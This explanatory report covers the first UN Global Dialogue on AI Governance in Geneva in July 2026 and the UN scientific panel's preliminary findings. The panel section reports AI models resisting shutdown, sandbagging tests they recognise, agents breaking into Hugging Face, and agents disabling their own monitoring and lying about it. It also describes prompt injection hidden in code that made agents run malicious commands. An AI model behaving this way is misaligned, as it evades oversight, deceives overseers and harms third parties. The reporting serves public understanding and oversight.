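# The First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Geneva, July 2026)

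## What is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and why did the UN create it?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the Dialogue") is a yearly United Nations (UN) meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss rules for artificial intelligence. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. A second meeting is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue cannot pass rules, and the UN did not set it up to write a treaty.

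AI governance is a loose term for the ways people steer how others build and use AI, most obviously through laws. In a release for the opening day, which the South African site IT-Online reprinted, the UN also counted technical standards, government purchasing rules and bilateral agreements. It complained that countries with advanced AI industries had shaped most of these, while the countries most exposed to AI's consequences had the least say.

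The UN General Assembly, which created the Dialogue, has limited powers. Each of its 193 member states has one vote, and it makes recommendations to states, usually by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Its resolutions are not legally enforceable, except for decisions on the UN's own budget, according to a guide by the children's rights organisation CRIN. The Assembly could therefore create a forum, choose its subjects and set its schedule, but it could not require the United States, China or any AI company to attend or to act on what they heard.

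### The case for a UN forum

The idea for the Dialogue came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and worked in government, business and civil society, but served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

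The best-known evidence in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, is a count of the countries that had joined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. These initiatives included the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, including 48 of Africa's 54 countries and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western states.

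The figure of 118 depends partly on the choice of sample. Several of the seven came from groups that are small by design, and the members left out regional agreements and three UN texts on AI in which nearly every country had a part. A different sample would have given a lower number, but it would hardly have changed the pattern behind the argument, which was that most governments had no part in writing the first international texts on AI.

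The Advisory Body also worried that separate groups of countries would adopt incompatible rules, or weaken their rules to compete for investment. It proposed a policy dialogue twice a year, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. At these meetings, governments would compare practices, discuss the reports of a new scientific panel and, if they chose, tell each other about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The members compared the link between the panel and the dialogue to the one between the UN's climate science panel and its yearly climate conference. They did not want the UN to govern every aspect of AI.

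Guterres gave a more political reason when the members presented their work. In remarks that the United Nations published, he spoke of serious concerns that a small group of countries and companies held the power of AI.

### From proposal to resolution

Governments took up the two proposals almost immediately. In September 2024, at the UN's Summit of the Future, they adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, a broad agreement on digital cooperation that covers issues from internet access to data. Under its fifth objective, they committed to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. They settled little else about either, except that the dialogue would meet "in the margins" of existing UN conferences and that the Compact would not cover military matters.

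States took until August 2025 to agree on the details. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, which began in New York that January. The third revision of the draft, on 24 June, added an explicit statement that the resolution covered only civilian AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. States handle military AI on a separate track, and the General Assembly had already passed resolution 79/239 on that subject.

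The General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, although states had disagreed over the text. Many Western states wanted an expert-driven scientific panel that was independent of governments, while many developing countries stressed sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by Laura Caroli and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS. Caroli and Mande called the result a "minimum common denominator", which seems fair and helps to explain why nobody objected. When the Assembly later appointed the panel's 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

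### What the Dialogue may and may not do

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or Resolution 79/325, participants in the Dialogue are to "discuss international cooperation", share best practices and lessons, and hold open discussions. States gave the Dialogue no power to negotiate, monitor anyone's conduct or settle disputes. They also gave it a development purpose, which is for AI to contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health, education and other areas) and help close digital divides. Safe AI is the first topic listed, but it is listed under that purpose.

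The seven topics are introduced by the word "including", so others can be added. The co-chairs of the first meeting grouped the seven into four themes and chose a minister and a non-governmental figure to lead the discussion of each. The United Nations' *Co-chairs' letter* (2026) reports 366 expressions of interest in these eight places, from almost 200 people and organisations.

| Theme in Geneva | Topics from Resolution 79/325 | Co-leads |
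|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Mark-Alexandre Doumba, minister, Gabon; Rashid Khan, co-founder of the company Yellow.ai |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open AI models | Dominic Alexander Smith, minister, Trinidad and Tobago; Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation |
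| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Development of safe systems; interoperability of governance approaches | Paula Bogantes Zamora, minister, Costa Rica; Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| Human rights | Respect for human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Óscar López Águeda, minister, Spain; Linda Bonyo, Lawyers Hub Africa |

The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build, adapt and govern AI and countries that cannot. Capacity building means helping the latter gain the skills, institutions, data and compute they need. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Interoperability here means that different countries' AI rules and standards work together without being identical, so a company that has tested a product for one market might not have to start again for the next.

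The seven topics do not include the sharing of AI incidents, which the Advisory Body had proposed, though delegates can still raise it. The General Assembly also changed the proposed schedule, settling on one meeting a year of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each meeting has a plenary that includes a segment for senior government figures, a presentation by the scientific panel, and thematic discussions.

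The written outcome of each Dialogue is a summary by its two co-chairs. The President of the General Assembly appoints one from a developing country and one from a developed country, and they choose the main topics and draft the summary themselves. States do not negotiate it line by line. Because the summary does not need their agreement, no single government can block it, but it also commits no government to anything. For the second Dialogue, the co-chairs must also consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. The Assembly may then decide whether the Dialogue continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session.

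The resolution also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel"). Its 40 experts assess existing research and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive": they may describe a risk and the evidence on ways to reduce it, but they may not tell governments which policy to adopt. They present the report at the Dialogue. The General Assembly did not require participants to respond to it, so the report's influence depends on whether ministers choose to take it up.

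On staff and money the resolution is thin. The Assembly asked Guterres to find support "within existing resources and mandates" and named no lead agency. In practice four UN offices formed a joint secretariat, as the United Nations (2026) listed them three weeks before the meeting:

- the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications;
- UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture;
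- the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies;
- Guterres's own executive office.

ITU and UNESCO coordinated the work. ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, told governments this in a letter, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026), and invited them to help pay for the event.

### The launch and the consultations

Guterres launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, during the General Assembly's high-level week. He said in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* (2025) that every country would at last have "a seat at the table of AI". His three goals were safe and trustworthy systems, compatible rules, and open innovation that everyone can use. CSIS noted that the United States' seat was empty that day, although Microsoft and Meta spoke.

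On 31 October the President of the Assembly appointed the first co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' ambassadors to the UN in New York, according to the United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes in the 80th session*. From January 2026 they ran six months of consultations. They met interested groups in New Delhi in February and invited them to a virtual session on 18 March, according to their invitation, reproduced in the University of Strathclyde's *United Nations Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). A call for written submissions stayed open until 30 April, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

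More than 1,500 submissions arrived. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most of the other groups put safety first, according to the UN's own reading of the submissions in a release carried by IT-Online. Respondents chose to write in, so the submissions are not a survey of world opinion. However, more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to Aneja and Gupta (2026) in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

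The co-chairs had a fairly modest aim for the meeting. At a briefing in Geneva, Tammsaar spoke of connecting existing initiatives rather than duplicating them, and Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the event a "dialogue of dialogues", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The EU shared that aim, but in its *EU Statement* (2026), read out in New York on 8 April, it objected that plenary sessions would fill more than one of the two days. The objection was reasonable, because the co-chairs' plan, the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, gave about nine hours to plenaries and four to the thematic discussions. Two themes would run at a time, so one person could follow only half of them.

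The EU also asked for a stronger title for the human rights theme and for a mechanism to track whether governments did what they had agreed. The title stayed the same, but the co-chairs reworded two other themes before the meeting. The new wording, published on the UN's programme page, is closer to that of Resolution 79/325. For example, "responsible and interoperable approaches" became "interoperability and compatibility of approaches". The co-chairs were probably being cautious, since states had already agreed to the resolution's language. The resolution contains no tracking mechanism, and the co-chairs had no authority to add one.

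Several civil society organisations said they had had no chance to engage and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue", according to a workshop report from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and rights groups.

### Meetings that are easy to confuse with it

The Dialogue is separate from the series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bletchley focused mainly on the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agenda widened as the series moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A host government runs each summit, chooses the guests and usually seeks signatures for a declaration. Countries can therefore show disagreement by refusing to sign, as the United States did in Paris in 2025, while China signed, according to CSIS. The Dialogue is open to every UN member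 by right and has no declaration to sign. López and Tammsaar did, however, hold their New Delhi consultation during the Indian summit in February 2026.

AI for Good is a summit that ITU organises in Geneva. In 2026 it ran from 7 to 10 July in the same convention centre as the Dialogue, and the two overlapped by a day. The General Assembly planned this in Resolution 79/325, which placed the first Dialogue alongside the summit. The Dialogue itself belongs to the Assembly, and ITU was one of four offices that supported it.

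The UN Dialogue is most likely to be confused with the "AI Governance Dialogue", an event ITU held on 10 July 2025 as part of that year's AI for Good. Its co-chairs were Majed Al Mesmar, the telecommunications regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. They closed the event with a ten-point statement, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), which covers topics ranging from transparency to the environmental impact of data centres and includes a point on the governance of compute and large models. The General Assembly had no part in the event and did not create the UN Dialogue until almost seven weeks later. ITU also treats the two as separate. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), its staff offered the ten points as a possible input to the new UN process.

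## What happened in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026?

The first Dialogue met at Palexpo, Geneva's convention centre. Plenary sessions took up about ten hours over the two days. Thematic discussions took up about six hours, two more than in the co-chairs' draft plan. The table gives the United Nations programme in Geneva time.

| Day | Time | Session |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | 08:20–09:30 | Opening ceremony |
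| | 09:30–10:30 | Presentation by the Panel |
| | 10:30–12:30 | Government statements |
| | 12:30–13:30 | Open floor and roundtable for companies, researchers and civil society |
| | 15:00–18:00 | Thematic discussions on opportunities and on AI divides, in parallel |
| 7 July | 09:00–12:00 | Thematic discussions on safety and on human rights, in parallel |
| | 13:30–15:00 | Panel on existing AI governance initiatives |
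| | 15:00–16:30 | Government statements, continued |
| | 16:30–18:00 | "Dialogue of Dialogues" |
| | 18:00–18:30 | Closing ceremony |

### The opening and the attendance

The morning began with a ten-minute performance by the composer Gadi Sassoon with AI agents and robots, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Guterres then gave the main speech, which included proposals on child safety, a global fund for AI and the environmental footprint of data centres. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, answered people who doubt that AI is the UN's business by pointing to the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on economic and social problems.

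Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, hoped the Dialogue would "spark a sort of San Francisco moment for AI" and that AI would one day become part of a public good. San Francisco is where the UN's founders drafted the Charter in 1945. Baerbock repeated the phrase when she met reporters that day and said it meant bringing everyone together to deal with a shared problem, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

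The comparison with San Francisco was generous, because delegates there spent two months negotiating a treaty and nobody in Geneva had the authority to negotiate one. Tammsaar set a much smaller goal for the two days, telling delegates that they were there to understand their differences better, not to remove them.

Sources differ on how many people came. Tammsaar welcomed "nearly 4,000", and a few minutes later the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said that more than 4,000 had registered and that more than 170 countries were in the room. The EU's figure of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries is probably a count of registrations too. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports that the Summary, which came out after the meeting, lists more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations, over 60 ministers and more than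 1,000 other organisations. These are probably the best figures, since the co-chairs could leave out people who had registered but did not attend.

Marianna Richardson gives the lowest count of countries, about 100, in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*. She attended for the G20 Interfaith Forum, a religious network. She may have been estimating who was in the main hall at one time, but that is a guess.

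Even by the co-chairs' count, about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent nobody. Turnout was still much wider than for earlier international work on AI. Tammsaar told reporters that he and López had wanted to include the countries that earlier initiatives left out.

### The Panel and the first government statements

The Panel had an hour to present its work. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, spoke first, and then seven members from seven countries each summarised one chapter. The Panel had written the Preliminary Report in about six weeks, and delegates found copies on their chairs. Ressa urged governments to "argue with the evidence", but the programme left no time for questions before the government statements began.

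Each country had three minutes. Leaders, their deputies and speakers for groups of countries had five. Microphones switched off automatically at the limit.

The highest-ranking guests went first. They were:

- Alar Karis, President of Estonia;
- Félix Ulloa, Vice-President of El Salvador;
- Mikheil Kavelashvili, President of Georgia;
- Mohamed al-Menfi, head of Libya's Presidential Council;
- Luc Frieden, Prime Minister of Luxembourg;
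- Russell Dlamini, Prime Minister of Eswatini.

Two of the six came from the co-chairs' countries, and none came from the G20 group of large economies. Neither the American nor the Chinese president took part. China sent its industry minister, Germany its digital minister, France a junior minister and Russia a deputy foreign minister. Communications minister Albert Rösti represented Switzerland, the host.

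Some leaders went further than the Dialogue's mandate. Frieden said that governments must be ready to adopt binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short, and gave military AI as his example. Dlamini wanted rules that regulators can enforce within countries and across borders, with audits and remedies. Kavelashvili warned of a "new digital tyranny" and called for an international legal framework. Karis spoke instead of shared standards and cooperation "among democratic partners", which is hard to reconcile with China's appeal, later that morning, for equal rights regardless of a country's social system.

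After 29 government statements, the co-chairs opened the floor to everyone else, and five people spoke. Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth organisation, asked everyone aged 30 or younger to stand and counted 10 or 15. She complained that governments were regulating young people's access to technology instead of the power of technology companies. A speaker from the Global Cities Hub, which represents local governments, said that cities had no part in the discussion although they use AI and live with its data centres. In one of the morning's few direct exchanges, a co-chair replied that the process had excluded nobody. A roundtable of five experts followed.

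### The first thematic discussion

In the afternoon, one group of delegates discussed how to close AI divides. The other discussed AI's opportunities and its social, economic, cultural and linguistic effects. Mark-Alexandre Doumba, a minister from Gabon, and Rashid Khan, a technology entrepreneur, led this second discussion. Khan asked what had worked, where, and under what conditions.

Karis gave the most detailed answer, according to the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*. Estonia's government began with schools. It trained teachers first, then introduced AI in upper secondary classes because those pupils would soon be at university. The country is too small to build its own system, so it worked with OpenAI and Google on a version for schools that discusses a question with pupils when they ask for an answer. Teachers can still use chalk and a blackboard. Karis said that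 all teachers and pupils now know what the tools can do, but he did not report whether pupils learn more.

South Korea's delegate gave a less positive account. When the country brought AI tools into classrooms, officials found that schools were not ready for them and that the people involved had drawn different lessons from the experience. This is compatible with Estonia's account, since Estonia trained its teachers before the rollout and made the tools optional, which may matter more than the software.

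Language was the other subject on which countries gave real examples. Karis fears that young Estonians will switch to English if AI works badly in their own language. A model can't learn modern Estonian from old books alone, so one of the main newspapers has given a public institution access to its articles from the 19th century to the present. Sri Lanka is building translation, speech recognition and text recognition as shared public infrastructure that services such as advice for farmers can use. Its envoy argued that language alone is not enough, since a system can handle a farmer's dialect perfectly but have no information about local farming or law. Yossi Matias of Google said that nearly half of the training data for major AI models is in English.

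Speakers disagreed more about jobs. Karis said that AI would not take jobs away and would leave people more time for interesting work. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national AI programme, was more cautious, comparing AI to globalisation, where the gains were real but governments misjudged who would receive them and how hard the transition would be for everyone else. Karis offered little evidence beyond an Estonian company that uses AI to write routine contracts, while Teo at least cited a precedent.

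The environment was not in the session's title, and an official from the UN Environment Programme asked the organisers to put it on next year's agenda. Jamila Venturini of the Latin American group Derechos Digitales wanted mandatory disclosure of the water and energy that AI uses. She also said there was little evidence that AI itself protects the environment. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, agreed that there is no standard way to measure AI's environmental impact. Companies differ in how they define a token, the small unit of text by which they bill customers.

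The sharpest disagreement was over sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and AI systems. Sri Lanka wanted countries to be able to run AI without giving up sensitive data or their independence. Nick Ashton-Hart, a consultant who sits on a UN working group on data governance, had warned earlier in the session that countries can take sovereignty too far. He recalled that governments had once considered separate national internets for similar reasons. He said strict rules on keeping data at home would leave developers with less varied data, making models worse for everyone. Khan called sovereignty and openness "partners, not opposites" in the closing summary. This may be true of some policies, but a country that forbids the export of health records is choosing sovereignty over openness.

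### The second day

The discussions on safety and human rights took place on the morning of 7 July. After lunch, a panel compared existing governance initiatives. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's development programme then presented a new version of the AI Resource Hub, an online catalogue of more than 1,000 UN projects on AI, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The meeting was supposed to connect separate efforts, but UNESCO's representative said that only 87 initiatives involved more than one UN organisation.

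When the government statements resumed, Germany announced a national institute to test advanced AI systems. Thailand invited other countries to use it as a "sandbox", a place to try out AI rules in practice, and Chile proposed an international network of such sandboxes. Indonesia's minister asked for "capacity before compliance", meaning that poorer countries need skills and computing resources before others expect them to follow detailed rules.

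She also said that AI rules need interoperability, not uniformity. Kenya's minister had said almost the same the day before, and Costa Rica's had made the point in other words. The three seem to agree, though only at a very general level. None of them said which of their own rules they would change to fit with anyone else's.

The last working session was the "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the organisers brought the results of the thematic discussions back to the full meeting. African representatives complained that high rates of visa refusal keep their experts away from international meetings, and some suggested "AI passports", according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

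### What three minutes allowed and prevented

The three-minute limit helped small states. The Maldives, with about half a million people, had as long to speak as China. Three minutes was also enough to present a good idea. Lesotho used part of its time to propose a framework for turning scattered government records into data that AI systems can use. Its deputy prime minister said that many African countries have plenty of data but have not organised it.

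Even with short statements, the three and a half hours for governments had room for only about 50 speakers at the pace of the first morning, fewer than a third of the delegations. Other countries could speak in the thematic discussions or email a text for the website. In the first thematic discussion, the chairs called at least ten speakers who did not come forward, including WWF and the governments of Togo and Ethiopia.

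The automatic microphone cut-off removed the ends of several speeches, where people tend to put their requests. Menfi promised five principles and ran out of time on the third. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, was cut off during the last of its four proposals. Iran's delegate was cut off during the last of five points, on a binding legal framework. A fellow from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, left a single request for the co-chairs' summary until the end, and the microphone went off in the middle of it.

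A bigger problem was that almost no speakers responded to one another. Because ministers read prepared texts, Luxembourg could ask for binding rules and Cambodia for governance that does not hold AI back, without either explaining how the two would fit together. Armenia's deputy minister put aside most of his own text to say that everyone agreed on the need to cooperate, but that the question "cooperate on what?" was missing from the discussion.

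Short, general points were the most likely to be taken up under these conditions. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, said in the first thematic discussion that access to AI does not create prosperity by itself and that countries need the capacity to adapt it. Khan repeated this in his closing remarks, as did delegates in the Dialogue of Dialogues. The co-chairs then included the need to build capacity, "not access alone", in the first of the four areas of convergence they reported, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

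## What did the UN's scientific panel report?

The Panel's main finding was that AI is improving faster than the methods for testing and controlling it. The Panel published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July 2026, five days before presenting it in Geneva. It also found benefits in medicine, science and farming, mostly from systems that do one specific task, but could not say how AI will affect employment.

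### How the Panel works

The UN ran an open call for Panel members from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members are 21 men and 19 women from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Their term ends on 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington.

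At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, who is Canadian, won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Ressa, who is from the Philippines, won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members then formed seven working groups:

- AI science and its possible future;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
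- the economy;
- security and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- governance and reliability.

The Panel's members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They ran no experiments, and their figures go up to May 2026. According to the FAQ, a full annual report was due in July, but the members delivered a preliminary one. They plan to publish the first comprehensive report in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue that May, according to the Panel's press release (2026).

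The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General* records Ressa calling it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" at the launch. She explained that 40 people from different backgrounds settle near the centre and that the most contested claims needed the most evidence. This probably removed some alarming claims, but it may also have removed some reassuring ones, so the report is not necessarily a lower bound on the danger. Ressa also called it "the minimum we all agree on", which implies more agreement than the members' own disclaimer does.

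The Panel may not recommend policies, but reporters at the launch kept asking it to, including on whether an international body should check new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and make its evidence less trustworthy. An AFP reporter objected that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had also spent years describing the science and that this "didn't work". Bengio answered that governments can discuss policy at the Dialogue, and that scientists can still argue for policies outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do.

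The report maintains that separation less strictly. The members wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. They also wrote that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and health, which comes very close to advising governments against a ban.

### Capabilities and benefits

The Panel measured progress mainly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The table gives the best scores in the report.

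| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier best score | Best score in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI | 8% | 45%, after 16 months |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing 1,507 known software flaws | 22.6% a year earlier | 83.1% |

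Some of these figures are already out of date. Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The rise from 88% to 94% halves the share of problems that the best model gets wrong.

It also brings the test closer to a limit that the Panel described. Once scores approach 100%, a benchmark can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Benchmarks can also mislead because a model may have memorised published answers during training, so evaluators keep more of their questions private.

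One measure that avoids the ceiling comes from METR, a research organisation that ranks software tasks by how long a human expert needs for them, then tests which ones AI agents can complete. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision. The length of task that the leading agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if they can complete a one-hour task today, they would be able to complete one of about three to eight hours a year later.

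The trend has also accelerated, from a doubling time of 6.6 months to one of 4.6 months since October 2024. If it continues, the Panel expects agents to complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The evidence comes from software, however, where an agent can often run its code to see whether it works. Progress may be slower in jobs where results take longer to check.

Developers also use AI to build the next generation of AI. The Panel cited a report that AI writes 75% of their new code. It also cited RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but do worse on eight-hour tasks. The members called these results a floor because models have improved since then. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which each generation speeds up work on the next. But the 75% figure doesn't show how much of the research AI does, and at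 the launch Bengio treated the loop as only one plausible scenario. He saw no evidence of a plateau but said companies could still "hit a wall" within a month.

The benefits were clearest where people already had a service that could act on the AI's results. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because an existing care network made sure patients got treatment afterwards.

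A 2025 trial in Türkiye illustrates why access to AI alone is not enough. Researchers assigned nearly 1,000 secondary school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor that gave guided hints, or without AI. During practice, students with the chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better. When the researchers later assessed what the students had learned, those who had relied on the chatbot underperformed. The tutor reduced this harm, but the Panel does not claim that students who used it learned more than those without AI.

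### Testing and deception

Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. The Panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. Leading developers hold back models they consider too risky, but they set the thresholds themselves. Nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds in a standard way, so the public depends largely on "developer goodwill".

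Two abilities of AI models make testing harder. The Panel defined deception as systematically misleading people or other agents about a system's knowledge, plans or capabilities. It also described evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with both abilities could do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, with or without being told to. The developer might then release it, believing it was harmless.

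Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel also cited research in which language models often detected that they were being evaluated, and other research in which models strategically underperformed. These experiments are good evidence that models can behave this way, but they do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use, and the Panel gave no estimate. The Panel wrote that deception is "increasingly observed in practice", but the paper it cited in that passage is a survey from 2024, which is weak evidence of a trend.

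The Panel discussed several ways to detect a deceptive model, all with limits. Evaluators can read its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helps only if the written reasoning is understandable and matches the process that produced the answer. Evaluators can also train a second program on the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models would have to grant.

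Another option is to monitor AI systems after release. The EU will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep incident databases. Monitoring works less well for models anyone can download, because their developers cannot see how people use them.

### Agents and instructions

No known scientific method can guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and the Panel reported growing evidence that some already disobey. Employers have no such guarantee for human staff either, but its absence matters more with agents because they work fast, increasingly direct other agents, and may hide what they are doing from their human supervisors.

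The Panel found that having a person check AI's work at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It suggested that people concentrate on tasks that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or a lot of context, and on results that software cannot yet verify. Nobody has turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure, such as how quickly a person must be able to intervene.

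Outsiders can also hijack agents. In one study, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents read, and the agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

The Panel's most concrete evidence on cybersecurity concerned Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and similar systems. One of these systems found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tools had run the code containing it 5 million times without detecting it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers can also use these systems to find flaws, so the effect on security depends partly on whether attackers or defenders adopt them faster.

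In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel made this the subject of its first thematic brief, which it announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to Bengio, the incident combined three conditions for loss of control that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it.

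The Panel offered two interpretations of the incident. The default one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were falling behind. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better security would fix the first problem but might only delay the second. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control. One incident cannot show how common such behaviour is, but it is stronger evidence than the laboratory results because the agents damaged the security of a real company that was not taking part in a test.

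By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. Four days later the company described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

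### Persuasion

Developers can deliberately make a model more persuasive. In research that the Panel reviewed, extra training after the main training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the prompt raised it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, not shares of people who changed their minds. Small open models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as the largest ones, so a persuasion campaign would not need much money.

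Between 15% and 40% of the claims made by models optimised for persuasion were probably misinformation, but false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In one experiment, such a model moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points.

That effect is very large, but it is a maximum, measured among people who had agreed to take part in a conversation. Voters who scroll past a message may react much less. According to the United Nations transcript, Rita Orji, who led the working group, told delegates in Geneva that existing studies measure only short-term effects and cover few countries and languages.

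The Panel was less consistent about real elections. In its main findings, it described documented cases in which deepfakes, or realistic fake recordings, had "heavily influenced" the result. In a longer passage on elections, it was more careful, noting for example that Romania's Constitutional Court had annulled a presidential election but that the role of online platforms was still in dispute. The careful version is easier to defend. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, but that count doesn't show that deepfakes change many votes.

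Deepfakes can also do harm without convincing anyone. Once people know deepfakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". The Panel concluded that governments should pay more attention to how companies design their systems, including whom they target and what they amplify. Orji argued that a company can remove a million posts and achieve little if its system then produces a million more.

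### Jobs and growth

The Panel reported two studies of employment that seem to conflict. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to comparable workers, which does not mean that 15% lost their jobs. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages.

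The members took the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. This is plausible, but the two results cannot establish it, because the American figure covers a narrow age group and the Panel gave no such limit for the Danish one. A single country could easily have fewer jobs for beginners in a few occupations and almost no change in total employment.

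Later studies fit that explanation fairly well:

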